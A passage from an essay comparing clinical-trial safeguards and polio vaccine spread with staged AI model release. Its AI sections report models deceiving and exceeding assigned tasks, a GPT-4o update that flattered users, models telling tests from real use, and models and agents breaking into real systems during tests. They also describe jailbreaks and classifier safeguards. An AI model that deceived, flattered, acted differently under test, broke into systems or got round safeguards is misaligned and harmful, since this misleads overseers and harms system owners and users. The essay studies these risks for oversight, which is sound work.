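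Stopping the supply of a drug doesn't help people it has already injured, and it comes too late for anyone who has had a treatment that works permanently. More than 1,200 patients have received the gene therapy Elevidys, and doctors cannot remove the gene it delivered. They can only monitor these patients' livers and treat any damage early.

Withdrawal works poorly when people can obtain the substance elsewhere. Dinitrophenol, a slimming drug that can fatally overheat the body, came off the American market in 1938. It is also a cheap industrial chemical, and decades later dealers were selling it online as a diet pill. More than 30 people in Britain had died from it by 2023, when the government began treating it as a regulated poison.

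## What an enrolled and bounded population makes possible

Stopping a drug is easiest during a trial, because the researchers have a list of everyone who takes it. Most of the other protections in drug testing depend on the same list. These protections work well as long as only the people on the list can be harmed, but some medical products, such as the live polio vaccine, can spread to people who never enrolled.

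### What the list is for

Before giving anyone the drug, researchers explain the known risks and ask for consent. The Nuremberg Code, which American judges set out after trying Nazi doctors for experiments on prisoners, makes voluntary consent its first requirement. Participants can't know every risk, since the trial is partly meant to find them, but they know that they are in an experiment and can leave it. Many of the Americans who took thalidomide from Merrell's unrecorded stock did not know they were in an experiment.

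Enrolment lets researchers exclude people the drug is especially likely to harm. It also gives them a denominator, the number of people exposed, which spontaneous reports lack. Follow-up examinations can reveal damage before participants notice it, and they record who stayed well.

If the drug injures someone, the researchers know whom to treat and compensate. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for research on people, calls for both. American federal rules require only that researchers in riskier studies tell volunteers whether treatment and compensation are available.

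A compulsory registry can restore some of these functions after approval, as natalizumab's did. But a patient who has to register to get an important medicine is less free to refuse than a healthy volunteer.

### Three assumptions that limit the loss

Enrolment limits the harm a trial can do if only enrolled people are exposed, any harm stays with them, and one person's outcome does not change another's. All three conditions hold for most tablets. For example, liver failure in one participant does not cause it in another.

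If *n* people enroll in a trial and each has a probability *p* of being harmed, the expected number harmed is *np* and the maximum is *n*. With 100 people and a 2% risk, researchers should expect two people to be harmed, and no more than 100 can be. This maximum holds even if researchers have badly misjudged the drug, so an ethics committee can know it before anyone knows the risk.

The number of people treated in a trial limits how many the drug can injure, even when the same cause injures them all. All six men who received TGN1412 fell ill because the drug acted on each of them in the same way. A shared cause makes it much more likely that everyone treated will be injured.

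The second assumption did not hold for the pregnancy drug DES, which caused cancer in daughters of women who took it. But the cancer could not spread from one daughter to another, so the number of cases could not exceed the number of exposed daughters.

Harm that spreads is different. Suppose each case causes an average of *R* further cases outside the trial. The first np cases lead to npR more, those lead to npR², and so on:

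expected cases = np(1 + R + R² + …) = np/(1−R), if R is below 1

If R is 1 or more, the sum has no limit. The table shows what happens when a trial of 100 people with a 2% risk produces the expected two cases.

| Further cases per case (R) | Expected total after ten rounds of spread | Expected total in the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 20 |
| 1 | 22 | No limit |
| 1.5 | 342 | No limit |

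A real outbreak ends when it runs out of people to infect or when someone stops it, but the size of the trial no longer limits its size. When R is near 1, small errors in R also change the expected total a great deal. If the true value is 0.95 instead of 0.9, the expected total doubles from 20 to 40.

Keeping the trial small also gives less protection when R is above 1. Halving the number of participants halves the expected harm when R is below 1. When R is 1.5, a smaller trial is less likely to start an outbreak, but if one starts, halving the initial cases delays its growth by less than two rounds.

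In 1955 Cutter Laboratories sold an injected polio vaccine in which some of the virus was still alive. Investigators linked 260 cases of polio to it, 94 in vaccine recipients and 166 in their families and other contacts. The total was about 2.8 times the number of cases in recipients, which corresponds to a reproduction number (R) of 0.64. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* reports that household contacts caught the disease about as often as in natural outbreaks, but that it spread little in the wider community.

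### A vaccine that spreads by design

Cutter's vaccine spread because of a manufacturing failure, but the oral polio vaccine normally spreads. It contains live, weakened virus that multiplies in the gut and leaves the body in stool. Other people can then catch it, and some who were never vaccinated become immune. In Mexico, 67 of 380 household contacts (18%) had vaccine virus in their stool at some point, according to *Characterization of Household and Community Shedding and Transmission of Oral Polio Vaccine*.

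Taniuchi, Famulare and colleagues (2017), in *Community transmission of type 2 poliovirus*, measured this spread in 67 villages in Bangladesh. They randomly assigned whole villages to different routine vaccines, so that neighbours in different groups were less likely to infect each other and distort the comparison. They then gave a sample of the children under five a live vaccine against type 2, one of the three types of poliovirus. Over the next ten weeks, 21 of 374 infants who had not received that vaccine shed the vaccine virus.

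The researchers obtained written consent for the children they vaccinated, and for the infants and household contacts whose stool they tested. But about 130,000 people lived in the area, and most of them could have been exposed to the virus without enrolling in the study.

*Vaccine-associated Paralytic Poliomyelitis in Immunodeficient Children, Iran, 1995–2008* cites a World Health Organization estimate that the oral polio vaccine causes about one case of paralysis per million births, among vaccinated children and their contacts. The vaccine virus can also mutate as it passes from person to person until it is about as dangerous as wild poliovirus. The first known outbreak caused by such a mutated virus was in Haiti and the Dominican Republic in 2000.

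R depends on the place as well as the virus. *Assessing the stability of polio eradication* (Famulare, Selinger and colleagues, 2018) models how the vaccine virus spreads under different levels of immunity, sanitation and social contact. In the model, the virus dies out where most people are immune, but it would spread almost as well as wild poliovirus in places with high transmission and no immunity. A trial in one town may therefore be a poor guide to how the same vaccine virus will spread in another.

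A few outbreaks also cause most of the harm. *Historical and current spatiotemporal patterns of wild and vaccine-derived poliovirus spread* covers 75 outbreaks of type 2 vaccine-derived polio between 2016 and 2023. The median outbreak had five cases, but the mean was 41.6 and the largest had 578. The smaller half of the outbreaks accounted for no more than about 6% of all cases, so anyone who had seen only a few typical outbreaks would have badly underestimated the danger.

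Withdrawing the vaccine did not end the problem, although withdrawing a tablet usually does. In April 2016, after wild type 2 virus had been eradicated, countries removed type 2 from the routine oral vaccine. Children born afterwards had less immunity in the gut, so any type 2 virus still circulating could spread more easily. Health authorities fought the resulting outbreaks with the old type 2 vaccine, which then started new ones. Peak, Lyons and colleagues (2024) count 80 new dangerous strains from 679 million doses in *Monitoring the Risk of Type-2 Circulating Vaccine-Derived Poliovirus Emergence*.

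### From thirty volunteers to two billion doses

Researchers responded by redesigning the vaccine. The new version, nOPV2, carries genetic changes that make it less likely to regain the ability to paralyse. In 2017 scientists in Belgium tested two candidates in "Poliopolis", a purpose-built village of containers. Two groups of 15 volunteers each spent 28 days there in quarantine, according to the University of Antwerp's *Candidate polio vaccines are safe and immunogenic*.

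The researchers accepted only healthy adults who had already had the injected polio vaccine, which contains no live virus. Volunteers had to avoid close contact with unvaccinated people and anyone with a weakened immune system until they stopped shedding virus. They also had to stay out of the Netherlands, because vaccination rates were low in its Bible Belt. The first three people in each group took the vaccine at least 48 hours apart, and an independent board reviewed their results before the other 12 took it. Staff collected all waste that might contain the virus for decontamination.

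Some volunteers were still shedding the virus when the quarantine ended. Among those who took the candidate that became nOPV2, about half were still shedding it after 23 days, and about a quarter after 36. The researchers let these people leave after four weeks with chemical toilets and containers for infectious waste, and asked them to remain in Belgium. Other people's safety then depended partly on whether the volunteers did what they had agreed to do.

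Poliopolis protected outsiders, but it could not show how often nOPV2 would cause outbreaks. A dangerous strain usually develops through a chain of infections among people with little immunity, and the researchers had built the village to keep such a chain from starting. These strains were also rare. Peak and colleagues found about 1.5 new strains per 100 million doses in Africa. At that rate, a trial would need about 200 million doses for a 95% chance of producing at least one.

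WHO authorised emergency use of the oral polio vaccine nOPV2 in November 2020. Between March and October 2021, seven countries gave about 111 million doses while laboratories sequenced viruses from patients and sewage. The viruses in all 251 samples retained the vaccine's main safety feature, and WHO then allowed wider use, as Tushabe, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) report in *Higher stability of novel live-attenuated oral poliovirus type 2 (nOPV2)*.

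Genetic stability was in effect a surrogate endpoint, because outbreaks take longer to appear. Peak and colleagues estimate that where health workers looked only for paralysed patients, about 60% of new strains were detected within a year of the vaccination campaign that started them. A review after eight months was therefore likely to miss many new strains.

In 2023 the Global Polio Eradication Initiative announced the first paralysis cases linked to nOPV2, in seven children in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Burundi. The Burundian patient was a four-year-old boy who had never had a polio vaccine, according to Medical Brief's *New oral vaccine linked to African polio cases*.

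By August 2024, after 1.19 billion doses, 18 dangerous strains had come from nOPV2. Peak and colleagues estimate that the old vaccine would have produced about 76 detected strains in Africa by then, so nOPV2 reduced the risk by 76%. An earlier estimate, which did not allow for the delay in detecting outbreaks, had suggested a tenfold reduction. The reduction ranged from 57% in the Democratic Republic of the Congo to 92% in Nigeria. Five of the eight authors worked for the Gates Foundation, which had funded the Antwerp trial, but the sequencing results also support their conclusion that nOPV2 is more stable.

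Namageyo-Funa, Greene and colleagues count 113 paralysis cases in outbreaks linked to nOPV2 up to June 2024 in *Update on Vaccine-Derived Poliovirus Outbreaks*. One strain spread from the Democratic Republic of the Congo to five other countries. Countries facing an outbreak had no risk-free option, but nOPV2 was better than using the old vaccine, which was more likely to start another outbreak, or letting the existing outbreak spread.

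GPEI's *Variant Poliovirus Outbreaks and the Type 2 Novel Oral Polio Vaccine (nOPV2)* (2025) reports that health workers had given more than two billion doses of nOPV2 in over 40 countries by November 2025. Cases of type 2 polio derived from either the old or new vaccines fell from 448 in 2024 to 161 in 2025 as of mid-November, according to GPEI's *Summary Report from the Twenty-seventh Meeting of the Global Commission* (2026).

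Surveillance can replace some of what enrolment provides. Health workers test paralysed children and sewage for poliovirus, and laboratories can use genetic markers to recognise strains that came from the vaccine nOPV2. In Uganda, Tushabe and colleagues found a strain in one sewage sample that had swapped genetic material with related viruses and lost all the vaccine's key safety changes. It was nearly as dangerous in mice as wild poliovirus, but it did not spread widely, probably because most local children had been immunised.

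Surveillance is a poor substitute for an enrolled and bounded population when the harm has to be stopped. Health workers can't recall a poliovirus that is already spreading, so they have to vaccinate the people around it. In northern Yemen, where insecurity prevented this, the Global Polio Eradication Initiative counted 30 cases of paralysis in the first ten months of 2025.

### Bystanders and ethics committees

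Many trials pose some risk to bystanders, but ethics committees have little guidance on how to judge it. The American rules they apply focus on risks to research subjects. *Bystander risk, social value and ethics of human research* (Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues, 2018) argues that existing regulation and oversight deal poorly with risks to anyone else.

The problem arose on a panel that considered whether researchers could ethically infect volunteers with the Zika virus to test vaccines. Zika spreads through mosquitoes and sex, and it can severely damage a fetus. A volunteer could accept the risk of a short illness, but could not accept the risks to a future sexual partner or that partner's child on their behalf.

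According to The Hastings Center, the panel concluded that a trial that deliberately infected volunteers might be justifiable in principle if it protected both them and bystanders. It advised against going ahead at the time because researchers were already planning ordinary field trials of vaccines, and deliberate infection might not have produced a vaccine much sooner. The volunteers' consent could not make up for the trial's weak social value.

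The University of Washington's *Clinical trials’ ethical liability* describes how Shah and colleagues want research funders to take the lead. Funders would look for proposals that put defenceless bystanders at substantial risk, or that have contentious risks and highly uncertain social value. They would send these to a small group of reviewers from a national database of scientists, doctors, ethicists, policy experts and patients' representatives.

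This would bring in expertise that a hospital's own committee may lack, such as the ability to estimate R. But a company that pays for its own trial has no outside funder to refer the trial for review, so regulators would need to cover those cases.

For trials like the one in Antwerp, committees would have to ask how the infection could leave the site and how researchers would know if it did. Researchers can ask some bystanders, such as spouses, for consent. They can't identify others in advance, and for those people they have to rely on containment and a strong reason for doing the trial.

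### Van de Poel's sixteen conditions

With many technologies, almost everyone affected is a bystander. The philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) asks why Apple could launch the iPhone without the years of trials a new cancer drug would have needed. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), by the philosopher Ibo van de Poel, argues that introducing any technology with little operating experience is a social experiment, whether or not anyone calls it one.

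Van de Poel starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. People can still change a technology early on, when they do not know its effects, but by the time they do, society may depend on it too heavily to change it. Van de Poel doubts that better prediction can solve this and proposes introducing technologies gradually, under conditions he adapts from medical ethics.

To find these conditions, he compared the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the Common Rule (the main American regulation on human research). He sorted their requirements under four principles and rewrote them for technologies whose risks may be unknown and shared.

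| Principle | Van de Poel's conditions for technology | Main roots in the medical codes |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid harm | Try other ways of learning first; monitor; be ready to adapt or stop; contain risks; scale up deliberately; avoid lock-in; preserve society's resilience | All three codes require researchers to minimise risk |
| Do good | Have reason to expect social benefits; assign responsibilities clearly | All three require benefits that justify the risks |
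| Respect autonomy | Inform people; get approval from democratically legitimate bodies; let people influence the experiment and withdraw from it | All three require individual informed consent |
| Be just | Protect vulnerable people; share risks and benefits fairly; make harm reversible or compensate for it | Helsinki and the Common Rule protect vulnerable people; Helsinki adds compensation |

Of Van de Poel's conditions, deliberate scaling up is the most like the phases of drug testing, but it draws as much on political philosophy as on medicine. Van de Poel takes it from Karl Popper, who wanted governments to try reforms on a small scale and learn from their mistakes before going further. Scaling up is useful only if the evidence from one step arrives before the next begins. With nOPV2, the sequencing results came in time, but most evidence about outbreaks did not.

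Containment can also conflict with learning, as Poliopolis shows. The better researchers isolate a technology, the less they learn about how it behaves in ordinary life. They therefore have to relax containment eventually, and should do so first where R is likely to be low. For a polio vaccine, that means a well-immunised community with good surveillance.

Reversibility can refer to the technology or to the harm. Health authorities can stop giving nOPV2, but they cannot recall the virus or cure a paralysed child. Van de Poel accepts compensation when harm is irreversible, though that requires finding the victims and someone responsible for paying them.

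Van de Poel's condition on benefits is weaker than the medical one. He asks only for a reasonable expectation of some social benefit, because nobody can reliably weigh the risks and benefits of a new technology. Most inventors could meet that standard, so most of the restraint has to come from the other conditions. He calls the conditions provisional obligations that stronger moral reasons can override, and warns against using them as a checklist. This makes them adaptable but leaves open how much containment is enough and who decides.

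### Who can consent for a whole society

Van de Poel's most important change is to replace individual consent with democratic approval. The engineering ethicists Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger had argued that engineers, like doctors, should obtain informed consent for their experiments. Van de Poel objects that nobody can identify everyone a new technology might affect, or tell them about risks that are still unknown.

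Individual consent would also give each person a veto over a project. If each of 1,000 residents has a 99% chance of agreeing, the chance that all agree is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. A veto might be acceptable if refusing left everyone else safe, but during a polio outbreak, one person's refusal would leave other people's children exposed to the disease.

Martin and Schinzinger suggested that a group representing people with similar interests and risks could consent for them. Van de Poel points out that they did not say whether the group had to be unanimous. If so, each member would again have a veto. If a majority was enough, some people would face a risk they had refused, and it would be misleading to say they had consented.

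He therefore drops the claim that everyone consents and asks instead for approval by a democratically legitimate body. This is a more accurate view of what a vote can do. A government can have the authority to impose a risk on someone who voted against it, as when it approves a chemical plant, but the government needs to justify that risk to the people who bear it.

Even with collective approval, a majority could sacrifice a minority for its own benefit. To guard against this, Van de Poel requires that people can influence the experiment and withdraw from it, that vulnerable people receive extra protection, and that risks and benefits are shared fairly. The right to withdraw is the weakest of these safeguards when harm spreads. Parents can refuse a vaccine for their child, but they can't withdraw the child from contact with a virus that is already circulating. Collective approval is most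 necessary when individuals can't leave, but it is also most dangerous then because the minority can't escape what the majority approves.

Sharing risk and benefit fairly is also difficult. More than 98% of nOPV2 doses went to Africa, which also had most of the outbreaks, so the region that bore the risk received most of the benefit. But within a country, vaccine-derived polio mainly threatens children the campaigns missed. GPEI estimates that 14 million children worldwide have had no vaccine doses, many in war zones where families have little influence over health policy.

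Public approval also depends on good information. *Socrates Untenured*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, notes that members of the public can ask whether a technology is safe but must rely on scientists for the answer. It cites genetically modified mosquitoes in Brazil that altered the local mosquito population in unintended ways. If the experts are wrong or have a stake in the project, voters can still approve, in a fair vote, something they would have rejected had they known more.

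It can also be unclear who should vote. Scientists design gene drives, which are genetic changes, to spread through a wild population, so they intend R to be above 1. Thompson (2017) argues that governing such research requires judging which institutions have the legitimacy to decide. A village council could approve a release that later reached the next country, just as the Congolese polio strain reached five countries.

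WHO's authorisation of nOPV2 was a partial form of international approval, and the first countries to use the vaccine had to meet strict criteria. But WHO relied on its own staff and independent experts, and the people who might catch the virus did not vote. Democratic approval is a better basis than individual consent for risks that a whole society shares, though it works best when the risk stays among the people the deciding body represents.

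## Staged AI release compared with Phases I to III

Some AI developers already scale up deliberately, as van de Poel recommends. An early case was GPT-2, a program that continued whatever text a user typed in. OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first released only the smallest of four versions, because it feared that people would use the program to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the largest in November.

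OpenAI released increasingly strong versions of the model, much as Phase I researchers raise a dose, but let anyone download each one. Between releases, it looked for misuse and measured how convincing the text was. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, people rated the credibility of the largest version's writing at 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 they gave the next largest. By August, two Brown University graduates had trained and published their own copy of the largest version, so a longer wait would have achieved little.

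Developers now keep many of their strongest models on their own servers and offer them over the internet, so they can widen access group by group. Their own staff usually try a new model first, followed by outside testers, selected customers and finally the public.

### The Mythos models

Anthropic followed this pattern in 2026 with its Mythos models. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, a skill that can help companies repair their products or help attackers break into them. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave access to Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Cisco and a few others so they could look for flaws in their own products first. Anthropic named the programme Project Glasswing.

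Amazon also offered the model through its cloud service, but only to organisations on an allow-list, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026). The list partly served the same purpose as enrolment in a trial, because Anthropic knew which organisations had the model and could cut off their access. However, it did not include the people whom misuse of the model would harm.

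About 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first two months, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). On 2 June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

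Glasswing was meant to let its partners repair their software before attackers had a comparable tool, which Anthropic expected many other companies to have within 6 to 12 months. A Phase II trial has no equivalent purpose, because it produces knowledge about a drug but does not make the public less vulnerable to it. Willison (2026), a software developer outside the company, supports the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* because the industry needed time to prepare. The nearest medical parallel is immunising a community before a virus reaches it. But partners found flaws faster than anyone could check and repair them, so the protection gained was less than the 10,000 discoveries suggest.

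On 9 June Anthropic released two products built on the same model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners with fewer safeguards. Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that check for dangerous requests and answers. They block risky requests in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and usually pass them to an older, less powerful model. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, early data showed at least 95% of sessions never needed the older model.

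*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. This works like the safety factor of ten in a drug's starting dose. Users lose some of the benefit, but the company gets some protection against its own mistakes.

A week before the release, Anthropic had written that it had not built safeguards good enough for general access and knew of no other developer that had. The company later said that it had doubled the number of people working on the problem in the month before launch, and its head of product management told Nolan that it now felt more confident. The work may have been finished in that week, but Anthropic did not state in either of its posts what test result would have justified the release, so readers cannot tell whether the safeguards met a fixed standard or the company changed its mind.

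No one could answer that question from the months of Glasswing either. Partners using Mythos Preview for defence were able to show what the model could do, but they had little reason to attack the filters that would later protect the public. Those filters were first exposed to the whole public on 9 June, three days before a government order led Anthropic to suspend both models for the rest of the month.

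### Each step beside its nearest phase

| Step in AI release | Nearest drug phase | Who can be harmed | What the company measures | Who decides what happens next | What can be undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Phase I | Staff, and outsiders if the model can act online | Abilities, errors, dangerous behaviour | The company | Access, but not actions already taken |
| Outside testing | Late Phase I | Much the same people | Dangerous abilities, ways around safeguards | The company, sometimes after government tests | Access |
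| Selected partners | Phase II | Partners and everyone their work affects | Usefulness, problems in real work | The company | Access, but not what partners have learned |
| General access | Sale after approval | Users and bystanders | Patterns of use, complaints, misuse | The company, unless a government intervenes | Access to a hosted model, but not to open weights |

Open weights are model files that anyone can download and run, as people did with GPT-2.

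Nothing in this sequence corresponds to Phase III. The Mythos line went from roughly 200 organisations to the general public without a large controlled comparison. The FDA can also block a drug's first trial or its sale, whereas an AI company makes all the equivalent decisions itself. Anthropic has, however, promised US government evaluators early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security.

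The small early steps also protect people less than in medicine, because the three assumptions that limit a trial's harm often don't hold for AI models. If a partner's password is stolen or its method leaks, people who never used the model can be hurt, and one person's success in misusing the model can help others do the same.

### A randomised trial with 153 novices

Controlled trials transfer well to AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help beginners with laboratory skills that someone could also use to make a dangerous virus. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area who had little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in summer 2025, the volunteers worked without human guidance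 on tasks such as growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

The researchers borrowed much of their method from medicine. An institutional review board approved the plan, the volunteers gave written consent and could leave without penalty, and the researchers registered their main outcome in advance. The judges did not know which group had produced each sample.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group's chance of success was 0.79 times that of the internet group (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with AI greatly hindering or greatly helping. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Both rates were far lower, and the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. To have the usual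 80% chance of detecting an increase from 6.6% to 13.2%, researchers would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as took part.

AI seemed to help modestly. In the AI group, 68.8% of people succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, and AI users tended to get further through the other tasks. Without the internet group as a control, readers might have credited AI with all of the AI group's successes, even though most people managed to grow cells with ordinary web searches.

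Completing these tasks was a surrogate endpoint for the ability to cause harm. Hong and colleagues supplied a fully equipped laboratory, so the volunteers did not have to set one up or obtain materials. The researchers also used models without safety classifiers, so they measured what the models could do rather than what a released product would allow. The volunteers consented only to the laboratory work, and no researcher could have enrolled the people who would be harmed if AI helped someone make a biological weapon.

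Another difficulty is that the treatment changed during the trial. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models in August 2025, and the AI group received both before the study ended. Hong and colleagues published their results the following February, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A trial of AI models can be out of date by the time it is published, whereas evidence about a drug keeps its value for years because the molecule doesn't change between Phase I and Phase III. Such a trial can still provide a baseline, and other researchers can repeat its design with newer models.

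### Forecasting rare answers

AI developers looking for rare harms face the same arithmetic as drug companies, but with much larger numbers. If a model answers 1,000 test requests without a dangerous response, the rule of three implies that the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 333. At a billion requests a day, that rate would mean about three million dangerous responses.

Unlike clinical researchers, who cannot return a patient to the same starting point, AI researchers can give a model the same request 10,000 times under identical conditions. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, using 313 harmful requests and five small models that anyone can download. When they took only the most likely answer to each request, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 tries at each, it had given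 at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this kind of information to predict what will happen at a larger scale. Their method starts with the probability *p* that a given request produces a harmful answer. Most of the danger comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, and a larger set of requests will contain worse ones. The researchers convert each probability into a score:

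score = −ln(−ln p)

Researchers then rank the requests by score. Among the riskiest ones, the score rises in nearly a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests, so researchers can fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it. Suppose tests show that the riskiest 1 in 100 requests each have at least a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of succeeding, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least a 1 in 10,000 chance. Extending the line gives the last three rows of this table.

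| How rare the request is | Chance of a harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001% | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1 in a million | 6.5% | Forecast |

A developer who tried 1,000 requests once each and saw no harmful answers could still learn from the probabilities of such answers that a much larger release would include requests that often produce them. These probabilities are an early warning, as raised liver enzymes were in solithromycin's trials.

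In one set of tests, Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000. For misuse, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. That is precise enough to tell a negligible risk from a serious one, but not to choose between two similar models. They checked forecasts for up to about 1,000 times as many requests as the test used, while a popular product may receive a million times as many as a typical test.

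Measuring small probabilities takes a lot of computing. Angell and colleagues reduce the amount needed by altering a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, and correcting for the alteration. If the altered copy gives a particular harmful answer half the time and the original gives it once in 10,000 tries, each appearance counts as 0.0002 of a case. Half of 0.0002 is 0.0001, the original rate. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than running the original model repeatedly. It requires access to the model's internal workings, so outside testers can use it only if the developer gives them that access.

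Both methods depend on choosing the right requests. Angell and colleagues found that an innocuous change of wording could shift the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues assume that real requests will resemble the test set, and they do not account for people who study a model's refusals and adapt their requests.

### Stopping at a gate

Evidence from tests protects the public only if a bad result can stop a release, as one did at OpenAI in September 2026. The company had launched GPT-6 Astra early that month and planned to follow it in October with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it expected to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*). On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the new model. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception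 and had gone beyond its assigned tasks without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

OpenAI gave up a product it had already prepared for sale, which is good evidence that its release review could stop a launch. But the company set the standard, ran the tests and judged the results itself, whereas a drug trial's data monitoring committee is independent and usually has stopping boundaries set in advance. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but the public does not know where the bar was or how far below it the model fell. Without that information, outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI would apply the same standard to a more profitable model.

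Anthropic's chief executive wants governments to require such gates. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for legislation, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators who work inside AI companies with nearly the same access as employees. These evaluators would resemble a monitoring committee, since they could see problems before the company decided to publish them. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), he also wants to block the training or release of models that reach set levels of ability unless safety and security have improved to match.

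Amodei also announced voluntary steps. Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and he said it would wait longer if safety work had not progressed enough. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the field before using that model to improve the abilities of later ones (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

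The 14-day wait may matter more than the six-week delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous abilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues during it. If Anthropic kept the 14-day wait throughout a period of rapid progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four weeks. These numbers come from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty. In staged exposure, a pause is useful only if researchers learn something during it that could change the next decision. As the Rennes trial showed, it also has to last longer than the harm takes to appear, and nobody knows how long that is for a dangerous tendency in an AI model.

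### An update that users liked too much

OpenAI had learned in April 2025 that a well-designed test can still miss harm. It was preparing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. The update did well on the company's standard tests. OpenAI also gave it to a small share of users and compared their reactions with those of people on the old version. The users with the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and finished releasing the update on 25 April.

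The new version flattered people. It praised poor ideas, encouraged anger and supported impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later and explained the following month that none of its release tests had measured flattery.

A larger user test would not have helped. The company had run something close to a randomised trial, but it used user approval as a surrogate for helpfulness, and people often approve of flattery. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the update, so the model had been partly trained to score well on the kind of measure OpenAI then used to evaluate it. Pfizer discovered torcetrapib's danger because ILLUMINATE counted deaths as well as measuring cholesterol. An AI developer also needs to measure harms directly, which requires anticipating what those harms might be.

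### Where a model behaves unlike a drug

Evidence about an AI model goes out of date faster than evidence about a drug, because companies keep retraining their models, connecting them to new tools and adjusting their filters. A model that could only write text poses different risks once it can send email or run programs, even if the model itself is unchanged. Anthropic replaced one of Fable 5's filters within weeks of launch. ABC News reports that METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. After each change, someone has to decide how many tests to repeat.

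Models can also sometimes distinguish tests from real use. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed several leading models a mixture of test conversations and real ones. The best model distinguished them far better than chance, though not as well as people did. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will make a release look safer than it is. Drug researchers blind patients and doctors, but the drug itself cannot recognise a trial and act differently because of it.

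It can be dangerous to make a test look real, and also to tell a model that nothing in the test is real. In September 2026, Anthropic reported four incidents in which its models had entered real computer systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had given the models internet access. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. In August, METR had reported a larger case, in which hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

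The owners of those systems had not agreed to take part in a test, and the models harmed them before the step at which anyone outside the companies should first have been exposed. Laboratory work on a drug doesn't expose the public unless something escapes, so drug law concentrates on the first human dose. AI models that can act on the internet are more like a live virus, because containment has to work before testing begins. Amodei's proposals reflect this. Lifland notes that they would require a risk assessment whenever a company starts to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and would let the government block internal use as well as public release.

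A drug's rate of harm in a trial gives some idea of its rate in ordinary use, because patients do not try to make the drug harm them. Once an AI model is public, however, some users try to make it fail. Those who want dangerous help look for a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets around the safeguards. Suppose one request in ten million would succeed. A million random requests would probably cause no harm, but one determined person can search for the request that works and publish it for everyone to use.

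Anthropic distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which obtain one kind of answer, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour. It proposes to score jailbreaks partly by how easily others could find or obtain the technique. This resembles measuring an infection's reproduction number as well as its severity. A company would therefore learn more about misuse from testing by skilled attackers than from a trial with thousands of typical customers.

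### Should a government have to approve AI models?

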